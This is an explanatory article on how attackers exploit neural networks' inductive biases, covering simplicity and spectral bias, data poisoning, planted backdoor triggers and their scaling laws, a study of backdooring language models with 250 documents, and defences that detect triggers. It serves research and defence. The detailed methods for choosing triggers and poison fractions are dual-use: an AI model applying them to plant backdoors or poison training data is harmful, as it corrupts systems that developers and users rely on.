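# How attackers can exploit a machine-learning model's inductive biases

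## What inductive biases are and how an attacker can use them

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as photographs into the names of what they show. A learning algorithm learns this rule from examples, called the training data. The examples alone never determine the rule, because many different rules fit all of them but give different outputs on other inputs. A learning algorithm's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Without an inductive bias, no model could do better than chance on inputs outside its training data. But these biases are fairly regular, so an attacker who knows them can plant data that the model will learn in a way the attacker has chosen, or write inputs that the model will misjudge.

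### Two rules for the same three points

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number from 0 to 18. The learner sees three of its values: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. What does the function return at 0? Most people would guess 0, because the rule $f(x) = x$ fits. So does this one:

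$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

"Mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the second rule matches every observation, and at 0 it returns 9. In total, $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, pass through the three points. For each value from 0 to 18, exactly $19^{15}$ of them return that value at 0, so the data give no reason to prefer 0 to 9.

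Coming from a small, tidy family of rules doesn't favor the straight line, because the cubics that begin with $x^3 - 4x^2$ also form a small family, with 361 members, the same number as the straight lines. The past success of simple rules doesn't favor it either, because getting from past problems to the next one is itself a learning task, and the same count applies to it. Results of this kind are called "No Free Lunch" theorems. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) discusses a version of the underlying argument that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 1980.

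An attacker can make the learner return 0 at 0 without supplying an example there. If he knows that the learner favours straight lines, three examples at other points are enough. If the learner favours the cubics instead, the same three examples make it return 9 at 0.

An inductive bias can work by restriction, when the learner cannot express other rules at all, or by preference, when it can express them but ranks them lower. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) draws this distinction and explains why restriction accounts for little in modern neural networks. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a standard data set random labels, and ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. A network that can fit noise excludes very few rules, so the training procedure determines which of the many perfect fits it learns. That procedure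 is usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) step by step to reduce the error. For linear models, one can prove that the result is the fit with the smallest weights overall. For deep networks, researchers usually speak more loosely of a preference for simple rules.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has no fixed meaning for a single model. A rule that is short in one notation can be long in another. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ seems simple because it has only one adjustable number, yet its members can sort arbitrarily large sets of well-chosen points into any two groups. The objection concerns explanations of why networks generalise, but it also applies to attacks. Knowing that networks prefer simple rules helps an attacker only if he can predict which of two cues will be simpler for the network.

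### Simplicity bias and the joined images

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how simple a feature is, at least for data they built themselves. Their measure uses the decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier's answer switches from one class to the other. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces the boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If a feature is a single number, and all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, one cut separates them. If the two classes instead alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts, so that feature is more complex.

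Each of their synthetic examples consisted of 50 such numbers. One needed a single cut and the other 49 needed four cuts each, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which destroys its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex features together had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed from the data. This tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones is called simplicity bias.

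The image version of the experiment is the one that later work keeps returning to. It joins pictures from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Every image in the first class has a handwritten 0 on top and a car underneath, and every image in the second has a 1 on top and a truck underneath. Shah and colleagues trained four common image networks on 50,000 such pictures. All four classified perfectly, and all four did it from the digit alone. Replacing the vehicle with a random one had no effect on their answers, although a network trained only on the vehicles gets 95.4% of them right. (Nobody counted straight pieces here. That the digit is the "simple" half is an analogy with the synthetic data, though hardly a controversial one.)

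Suppose that an attacker supplies the training pictures for a program meant to tell cars from trucks, and has pasted the digits onto them. The digit is a shortcut, an easy cue that predicts the label in training but not in the intended task. The trained model classifies every test picture from the same source correctly, but the attacker can make it classify any car as a truck by putting a 1 above the car. The model is close to useless on photographs without digits. Makers of "unlearnable examples" (training images altered slightly so that a model trained on them fails on clean images) aim for the same outcome with far less visible changes. The attacker only needed to know that a digit is easier for the network to learn than a truck.

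The attacker did need control over every training image, which is hard to get. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) repeated the experiment with digits that matched the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. At 100% they confirmed the earlier result, with the network misclassifying every image in its worst group, among those whose halves disagreed. At 99% and 95% the networks learned the lower half well. The researchers also tested whether the networks contained information about the lower half by training a new final layer on a small set of images in which the digit did not predict the label. In most cases the information was there, even when the original network had not been using it. The exception was the hardest case, in which the digit matched the label in every training image and the lower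 half was a CIFAR photograph.

A network can ignore a feature weakly, by learning it but not using it, or strongly, by not learning it properly. In one example of the weak kind, networks were trained to classify birds in pictures where waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land. They scored 38.4% on the combination of bird and background they handled worst, but 94% when the background was greyed out at test time. They had already been trained on a large general image collection, which probably helped. An attacker benefits from either kind of ignoring, but the model's owner can easily fix the weak kind if they have some clean data and know that something is wrong.

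Why should one mismatched picture in a hundred make such a difference? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account in terms of data compression. Treat the learner as looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed part, the number of bits $L$ that it takes to write down the rule, and a part that grows with the data, the average number of bits $D$ that the rule wastes on each example because it predicts imperfectly. With $N$ examples the total is $L + N \cdot D$. A complex rule costs more at the start and wastes less later, so it overtakes the shortcut once

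$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the complex rule does, the denominator is zero and no amount of data makes the learner switch to the complex rule. This is the attacker's best case, and it matches the contrast between 100% and 99%. On a test set of coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved from one feature to another as this theory predicts. More data is not always safer, though. The theory predicts that past a second threshold, the learner adopts complicated cues that predict even better but hold only under the training set's conditions.

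A cue that predicts only 95% of the labels is sometimes strong enough for a network to rely on. In another of their synthetic experiments, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with features that predicted all of them but needed six cuts. The networks still used only the noisy feature and reached about 95% accuracy. In terms of the formula, the better fit to the data did not outweigh the added complexity. How reliable a planted cue must be depends on how hard the legitimate features are to learn, and none of these papers gives a general number.

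Simplicity bias also makes small changes to an input more effective. A classifier that uses only one feature can be fooled by a small change to that feature. If it used all the features in the synthetic data, it would be robust, because an attacker would have to shift a good share of them at once, and the size of the change needed would grow with the square root of the number of features. The researchers looked for universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that cause errors when added to almost any input. On the joined images, the perturbation for one of the networks used 99.3% of its allowed size on the digit's pixels. On the synthetic data, three quite different architectures had essentially the same universal perturbation, so an attacker could have computed it on one and used it on the others. That comparison used artificial data with one cue much simpler than the rest, and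 natural images rarely have such a clear difference between cues.

Two standard remedies helped only in part. The first is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. When the data had many equally simple features, different networks relied on different ones, and combining ten networks raised accuracy by about 20%. When one noisy feature was simplest, every network relied on it, so they all made the same mistakes and ten did no better than one. The second is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs deliberately perturbed to mislead it. On the joined images, this raised accuracy under attack by small perturbations from roughly zero to 98% or more, but the networks still did not use the vehicles. Adversarial training would therefore have stopped an attacker who makes faint changes to the digit, but not one who replaces it with another digit.

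Other networks besides these image networks have the bias too. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) established it rigorously for a small class of networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, and *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that longer training on joined images did not remove it. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, typically learn interactions among few inputs before those among many, according to work reviewed in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a result from the same year that comes close to an attack: transformers' simplicity bias is so strong that one can construct data sets from which they fail to learn when the data are noisy.

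### Spectral bias and the two meanings of frequency

A second bias is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying parts of the target function before rapidly varying parts. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network learned the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so the order did not depend on which wave contributed most to the error. This happens partly because a rapidly oscillating function needs large weights, which gradient descent can only build up gradually. The fast components are also more fragile, and decayed well before the slow ones when the researchers nudged the trained weights in random directions.

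Their experiment with handwritten digits bears more directly on poisoning. They corrupted the training targets by adding a wave that varied with the input, sometimes slowly and sometimes quickly. Slow corruption damaged performance on clean data. Fast corruption did little harm at first, because the network learned the true pattern early and fitted the corruption only later, so stopping training before then avoided most of the damage. The experiment was not about attackers, but it fairly plainly implies that someone who can falsify a limited number of labels should do more harm with a smooth pattern of errors than with scattered ones.

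In one case from theoretical physics, this bias alone was enough to predict surprisingly well which function a network would learn. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, trained small networks to satisfy a symmetry condition that infinitely many functions satisfy, and fixed little else apart from the function's value at one point. Training produced nearly the same smooth function each time, and it agreed with the physically correct one to within a few percent.

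"Frequency" here means how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. Image frequency is a different quantity, which measures how quickly brightness changes across a picture. An evenly grey picture has an image frequency of zero, while sharp edges and fine textures have high image frequencies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the slow-to-fast order in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their paper, *Frequency Principle*, they define both kinds of frequency and warn that they mean only the function's. Others have been less careful, and *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), for example, puts the two under a single principle.

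Image frequency and function frequency are easy to confuse when discussing attacks, because an attacker's pattern has an image frequency while the rule that ties the pattern to a label has a function frequency, and one can be high while the other is low. A fine checkerboard laid over a photograph has the highest possible image frequency, but the rule "truck if the checkerboard is present" is very smooth: it adds up the pixels with alternating signs and compares the total with a threshold. A flat grey patch has an image frequency of zero, but if its label flips with every small step in brightness, the rule oscillates rapidly. Other things being equal, spectral bias predicts that the network learns the checkerboard rule early and the patch rule late, the reverse of what "low frequencies first" would mean if it described images. Networks may well have preferences about image frequency too. *Spectral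 methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filters in convolutional networks act on the image and not on the model's function. But any preference about image frequency would have to be shown separately from spectral bias.

### Where an attacker gets in, and what he knows

An attacker can exploit a model's inductive biases in three main ways. One is to poison the training data, which means altering or adding examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The poison fraction is the share of the data that the attacker controls. It was 100% in the joined images, but most of the attacks that matter in practice must work with much less.

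An attacker can plant a backdoor, a chosen behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern or word. Attackers usually do this by poisoning, but unlike an attack meant only to degrade the model, a good backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so the owner has no reason to look for it. Shah and colleagues note that earlier backdoor attacks exploited networks' tendency to learn superficial patterns.

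An attacker can also leave training alone and craft inputs for a finished model. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to cause a trained model to make a mistake. For both backdoors and crafted inputs, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

What he can do also depends on what he knows. The table continues the example of cars and trucks.

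| What the attacker knows | What he can do with it |
|---|---|
| The data only | Add a cue that looks easier than the vehicles, and trust that the network will take it |
| The type of architecture | Train a surrogate (a stand-in model of the same type) and check that the cue wins |
| The full training recipe | Rehearse the whole training run and find the smallest poison fraction that works |
| The weights | Calculate which small change to a given picture will flip this model's answer |

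What an attacker can know about a model depends on the attack. Someone who poisons a model's first training run acts before the final weights exist, so at best he knows the training recipe. If the victim instead trains a published model further, the attacker can study the starting weights. Someone who crafts inputs for a trained model may have its full weights if the developer has released them. Otherwise, he can design the attack on a surrogate model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

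The first three rows of the table describe how a kind of network learns, and only the last describes one particular model. A general bias holds across many models, so anyone can discover it by training their own networks. The details of a particular model depend partly on chance. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on data whose features were all equally simple, the networks came to rely on different features solely because their random starting weights differed. An attacker who knew only the general bias could not have told which feature to tamper with, and would have had to inspect the particular model or experiment on it. With the joined images, this would have been unnecessary because all four networks used the digit. An attacker who controls enough of the data can try to make any model rely on the same feature, by adding a cue so much easier to learn than everything else that it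 hardly matters which model the victim trains.

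## Mathematical models of what a backdoor costs the attacker

An attacker planting a backdoor has to get every poisoned example into the training data, and each one is another that somebody may find. A stronger trigger works better but is easier to notice. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger the trigger must be when the attacker can poison only a few examples, using a model small enough to solve exactly. The answer depends on whether training adapts the model's internal representation to the data (feature learning) or barely changes it (lazy training).

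### Three clusters and one neuron

The clean data form two clouds of points, one for each class, with the same bell-shaped scatter around their centres. Say that one cloud is cars and the other is trucks. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the cars, shifts each of them by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and relabels them as trucks. The direction $v$ is the trigger and $\alpha$ is its strength. The training set now has three clusters:

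| Cluster | Share of the training set | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cars | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $\mu$ | $+1$ (car) |
| Clean trucks | $1/2$ | $-\mu$ | $-1$ (truck) |
| Poisoned cars | $\pi/2$ | $\mu + \alpha v$ | $-1$ (truck) |

Because $\pi$ is a fraction of the cars alone, the poisoned fraction of the whole training set is $\pi/2$. At test time the attacker adds the same shift to a car and succeeds if the model classifies it as a truck.

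The model is just one neuron, of a kind called quadratic, which gives each input $x$ a score:

$$f(x) = c + w\cdot x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,(u\cdot x)^2$$

The model outputs "car" when $f(x)$ is positive and "truck" when it is negative. Without the last term, it would be an ordinary linear classifier. The last term is $\beta/2$ times the square of the input's distance along a direction $u$. Training sets $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label.

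In the lazy version, Seddik and Seddik hold $\beta$ at zero, so that only the linear classifier remains. Leaving the neuron's direction $u$ at a random starting value has nearly the same effect, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction hardly overlaps with the trigger. In the feature-learning version, they point $u$ at the trigger (with a correction for the shape of the scatter) and fit $\beta$ during training. For the main results, they also assume that the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between cars and trucks, again after correcting for the scatter, because otherwise even a clean model would react to the trigger.

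If the data are clean, the fitted $\beta$ is zero in the feature-learning version too. Cars and trucks scatter equally far along the trigger direction, so the squared term doesn't help separate them. In poisoned data, the poisoned cars are the only points that typically lie far out in that direction, and all of them are labeled "truck". A negative $\beta$ lowers $f$ for these points and has little effect on the others, so least squares now gives a negative $\beta$, and the neuron becomes a trigger detector.

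### Where the two exponents come from

Let $A$ be the size of the trigger's shift, measured in standard deviations of the natural scatter along it, and let $S$ be the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either clean centre, also in standard deviations. When poison is rare, least squares gives each term a weight proportional to the share of poisoned points and to the term's size on those points. On a test input with the trigger, the model multiplies this weight by the term's size again, so the size counts twice.

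Without feature learning, the weight along the trigger is about $-k\pi A$, where $k = (1+2S^2)/(2+2S^2)$. A triggered test car lies $A$ further out, so its score falls by

$$k\pi A \cdot A = k\pi A^2$$

With feature learning, $\beta$ is about $-k\pi A^2$, and the squared term on the test car is about $A^2/2$. The score falls by a further

$$k\pi A^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}k\pi A^4$$

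A typical clean car has a score of $S^2/(1+S^2)$, which doesn't depend on the trigger, so the attacker needs a drop of a fixed size. Since $A$ is proportional to $\alpha$, he has to keep $\pi\alpha^2$ constant in the first case and $\pi\alpha^4$ in the second. That gives the two scaling laws:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{ (no feature learning)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{ (feature learning)}$$

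The approximations above hold only while the drop is small. The exact solution levels off, but as poison becomes rare it still depends on the same two products. In that limit,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{E}{1+E}\right)$$

where $E$ is $\pi A^2/2$ without feature learning and $\pi A^4/4$ with it, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

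Suppose $S = 1.5$, which makes the clean model 93% accurate, and the attacker wants 90% success. With $\pi$ at 0.1%, the formula requires a shift of about 79 standard deviations without feature learning and 10.6 with it. With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times stronger without feature learning, or 793 standard deviations, and $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger with it, or 33.5.

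Even 33 standard deviations sounds impossible to hide, but the unit is the natural scatter along the trigger's own direction. Where photographs hardly vary at all, many standard deviations can still be a faint pattern. The attacker therefore does best with a trigger that points where the data vary least. (Seddik and Seddik's commentary has this the wrong way round and calls high-variance directions cheaper. Their formula, in which $A = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$ and $\Sigma$ describes the scatter, implies the opposite.)

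In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove the same preference for low-variance directions in linear models trained on squared error, and observe it in a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. But their attacker works under a different constraint. He can make the trigger as strong as he likes in the training data, but its strength at test time is fixed, as the size of a sticker on a stop sign might be. A stronger training trigger therefore eventually hurts the attack. The weight the model puts on the trigger has the form $a\alpha/(b + c\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength in training. This weight rises to a peak and then falls, because a very strong trigger moves the poisoned points so far out that a tiny weight is enough to classify them. The ResNet-18 showed the same peak at a 5% poison fraction.

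The weight in Seddik and Seddik's linear model has this shape too. Success keeps rising in that model only because the test trigger grows along with the training trigger. Both theories also predict the same effect of using less poison. Flynn and colleagues' formula implies that the peak weight is proportional to the square root of the poison fraction. With 100 times less poison, the attacker gets at best a tenth of the weight and needs a test trigger ten times stronger to compensate.

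### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network in both a lazy and a feature-learning regime on synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At every poison fraction they tried, the feature-learning network needed a weaker trigger to reach a 60% or 90% attack success rate. This is the best evidence that the effect extends beyond a single neuron, although it supports the direction of the effect more than the exact exponents.

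To test the exponents, they returned to the quadratic neuron. They measured the averages and scatter of two classes from each image collection (3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, ships and birds), drew 10,000 artificial points with the same statistics, and searched for the weakest trigger that worked. The fitted exponents were close to $-1/4$ and $-1/2$, but the artificial points are Gaussian by construction, so the fit mostly confirms the algebra. The values of $\pi$ ranged from 1% to 36%, far more of a large training set than an attacker could expect to control.

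They also report success rates at particular strengths. These are the figures for $\pi = 1\%$:

| Data | Trigger strength | Success with feature learning | Success without | Clean accuracy with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.85 |
| MNIST | 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
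| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.71 / 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.66 |

The MNIST contrast of 0.97 against 0.15 at strength 1 is striking, but the linear model also gets 15% of clean images wrong, so the attack achieved nothing against it. The last column only partly fits the theory, which predicts that the two versions will be equally accurate on clean data when poison is rare. Both are 93% accurate on the synthetic data, but they differ by 12 points on MNIST, so the two models there probably differ in more than their response to the trigger.

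In both versions, adding poison barely changes clean accuracy. According to the theory, this is because poison makes the model slightly worse on one class and slightly better on the other, and the two changes cancel except for a term of order $\pi^2$. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) considers a different trace that poison can leave, a "spectral signature". If the poison is strong enough, the model's loss curves most sharply along the trigger's direction, which an owner could look for. Unlike linear models, models that use nonlinear kernels (fixed measures of similarity between inputs) have a range in which the backdoor works without leaving this trace. Kernel models don't learn features, so nonlinearity alone can help the attacker hide.

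### What the model leaves out

The model is limited to one neuron, and pointing $u$ at the trigger by hand assumes what feature learning is supposed to achieve. Seddik and Seddik tested the second limitation by letting training choose $u$ as well. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger when the shift was 4 standard deviations, and 64% when it was 16. Attack success stayed within 0.03 of the best possible. Partial overlap is often enough, because the $-1/4$ law applies once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is only a tenth when $\pi$ is 0.01%. However, they ran this test at $\pi = 10\%$, and the pull towards the trigger weakens as poison gets rarer. It is therefore less clear that gradient descent would find the direction in a reasonable time at the fractions that matter for large models.

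The model also puts a ceiling below 100% on the attack's success rate, however strong the trigger, because random variation in the car-like part of the input still carries some triggered cars back over the boundary. Feature learning makes the ceiling easier to reach but doesn't raise it when poison is rare. In that case the ceiling is $\Phi(S + 1/S)$, which is always at least about 97.7% because $S + 1/S$ is never less than 2.

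A more serious problem is that the scaling law conflicts with the finding that motivates the paper. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents with the same trigger backdoored language models about equally well whether they made up 0.0035% or 0.00016% of the training text. Seddik and Seddik offer their law as a mechanism for this. But in their model, for the attack to work equally well after a 22-fold fall in the poison fraction, the trigger has to be about 2.2 times stronger with feature learning, and about 4.7 times stronger without it. If the trigger stays the same, the attacker has to keep the fraction constant, so the number of documents he needs grows in proportion to the training set, with or without feature learning.

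This model cannot predict a constant number of poisoned examples, because it minimises the average error over an infinite population, where poison can be measured only as a share of the data. It does explain why diluting the poison protects a feature-learning model less than estimates from linear models suggest. Larger models may react more strongly to the same trigger, but that would not explain why varying the amount of clean text made little difference when Souly and colleagues kept the model's size fixed.

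### Spare capacity

A fixed number of poisoned examples does follow from an earlier theory. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers a learner that picks, from a family of rules containing the true one, a rule that makes no mistakes on the training set. The family's memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which it can give arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary data. A backdoor exists if the attacker's trigger can move inputs into such a set, and no backdoor meets the paper's criteria if the capacity with respect to the attacker's possible triggers is zero.

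Their simplest example is a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, used on data that occupy only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions. Its capacity is at least $d - s$, because each unused dimension can hold an instruction that doesn't affect how the classifier labels ordinary data. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, the attacker can use a random direction without knowing which dimensions are unused. The capacity is zero for linear classifiers on data that fill a solid convex region, if triggers must stay inside that region. But other families can have capacity even when the data fill the space. For example, if the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the classifiers in the family can switch their answer more often than the true rule does, the extra switches provide capacity even though the data cover the whole interval.

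The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attempt fails, and VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear. Clean examples never carry the trigger, so a learner that fits everything has no reason to drop the trigger rule, however many of them it gets. This comes closer to what Souly and colleagues observed than the scaling laws do. But it accounts for only part of it: the VC dimension generally grows with the size of the model, and the number of documents in their experiments did not. (The formula gives a number that is enough, so a smaller one doesn't contradict it.)

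Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, point out that this number can be very large when the attacker wants few failures. They prove that a single poisoned example can be enough if it is strong enough. For a linear classifier, the strength $r$ must satisfy

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

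Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ bounds their size, $C$ is a training setting, and $\tau$ bounds how closely any clean example lines up with the trigger. In general, the attacker again needs a stronger trigger as $n$ grows, to offset the dilution. In experiments, the attack worked at strengths far below this worst-case bound. If $\tau$ is zero, meaning that no clean example has any component along the trigger, the bound shrinks to $1/\sqrt{C}$ and no longer depends on $n$.

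This suggests that the theories differ because they make different assumptions about the clean data. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so adding more keeps the weight along the trigger closer to zero. In Manoj and Blum's linear example, the clean data have no component along the trigger, so adding more has no effect. A phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text may be close to the second case, which would help explain why the number of documents is constant. None of these papers tests that explanation on a language model.

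Zero capacity also does not rule out a backdoor. Seddik and Seddik's clouds of points fill the whole space, and the attacker can still backdoor their linear model. This does not contradict Manoj and Blum, whose criteria require a rule that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones, whereas least squares tolerates some mistakes. An attacker who accepts a few failures can use regions where clean data are very rare rather than absent.

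### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's owner cannot tell a trigger from an ordinary feature by looking at the training data alone. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual, but the picture is plausible and the label is right, so a detector has no clear grounds for rejecting it.

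Some backdoors arise without an attacker. In the unmodified ImageNet data, tennis balls predict the label "tennis ball" so well that adding one to another picture can change a model's prediction. Earlier work found the same effect with antlers and the label "deer" in CIFAR-10. These features are backdoors by most definitions, but removing every example that supports them would also remove good training data.

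Anyone who wants to detect planted triggers therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues review the assumptions behind existing defences. Some defences look for outliers in the model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, an assumption that can fail when the attacker leaves the labels correct. Defences with mathematical guarantees tend to assume that the model doesn't need any feature that appears in only a few examples, but real datasets contain many useful features of that kind.

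They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output for the correct training label on examples with a given feature, when $k$ of its training examples had that feature. The feature's strength at $k$ is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the difference made by one more training example with the feature. This measures how readily the learning algorithm learns the feature, so it depends on the algorithm's inductive biases as well as on the data.

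To test the assumption, they ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and for each they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned data. The assumption held in seven cases. In the eighth, with 5% of the images poisoned, half of the poison already had the full effect, so further examples changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The fraction $E/(1+E)$ in Seddik and Seddik's formula flattens in the same way. When the networks were trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the strength was measurable again. The researchers then removed the most suspicious tenth of the training set, or a fifth in the eighth case, and trained again. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had been as low as 11%, rose to at least 83% in every case, while accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 points.

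An attacker can also violate this assumption by choosing a trigger weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that the natural feature would then make a better backdoor than the planted one, so there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. This reasoning is fair, but the owner presumably wants to keep a natural feature that helps the model, and the attacker may accept a trigger that works less often.

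## Proofs that training can prefer fragile classifiers

In some settings, ordinary training on unpoisoned data provably produces a classifier that small changes to the input can fool, even though a robust network could fit the same data. The cause is implicit bias, the part of a learner's inductive bias that comes from the training procedure. Gradient descent tends towards a particular kind of solution among all the weights that fit the data, and for some networks researchers have proved theorems about which kind.

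### Maximum margins

A network can sort inputs into two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, by the sign of a score $\Phi(\theta; x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights. The margin is the smallest value of $y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ among the training examples, so it is positive if the network classifies them all correctly. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the score by a fixed power of that number. Doubling the weights therefore raises a positive margin without changing any classification. The usual training loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\Phi})$, never reaches zero, so training can keep enlarging the weights forever while their proportions converge.

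Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, start from a theorem about where the proportions settle, due to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky. Suppose that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) brings the average loss on $n$ examples below $1/n$. The proportions then converge to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of this problem:

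$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give a margin of 1, which is equivalent to finding the largest margin for weights of a given size. The best solution satisfies the KKT conditions, but other points can too, just as the slope of a curve is zero at the bottom but can also be zero elsewhere.

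A large margin makes a linear classifier robust to small input changes, because the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. In a nonlinear network, training can find small weights and still leave the boundary close to the training points.

### Networks that use few directions

The proofs of simplicity bias rest on similar theorems. Morwani and colleagues assume that the features are independent of one another once the label is known. They also assume that only one feature separates the classes with a single cut, and that at least one other separates them perfectly with more cuts. Their network has one hidden layer with infinitely many neurons and is trained so that it learns features. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the single-cut feature, however many others there are. For lazy training,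 they prove this only for one much more specific kind of data.

They also looked for the effect in photographs by training a small network on the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50, a standard image network, computes for each picture. In a two-class task, a single direction in this 2,048-dimensional space determined most of the small network's answers. When the researchers combined one photograph's value along that direction with everything else from another photograph, the network's answer matched the first photograph's label 90% of the time and the second's 50% of the time, which is chance.

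In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov drop the assumption that a single linear boundary separates the classes. Their two-layer networks start with very small weights, so the output is at first close to zero for every input, and the neurons hardly affect one another's training. Each neuron's growth depends on how well its direction matches the labels on average, and the neurons in the few best directions soon grow much larger than the rest. The number of these directions doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so a network with thousands of neurons behaves roughly like one with only a few.

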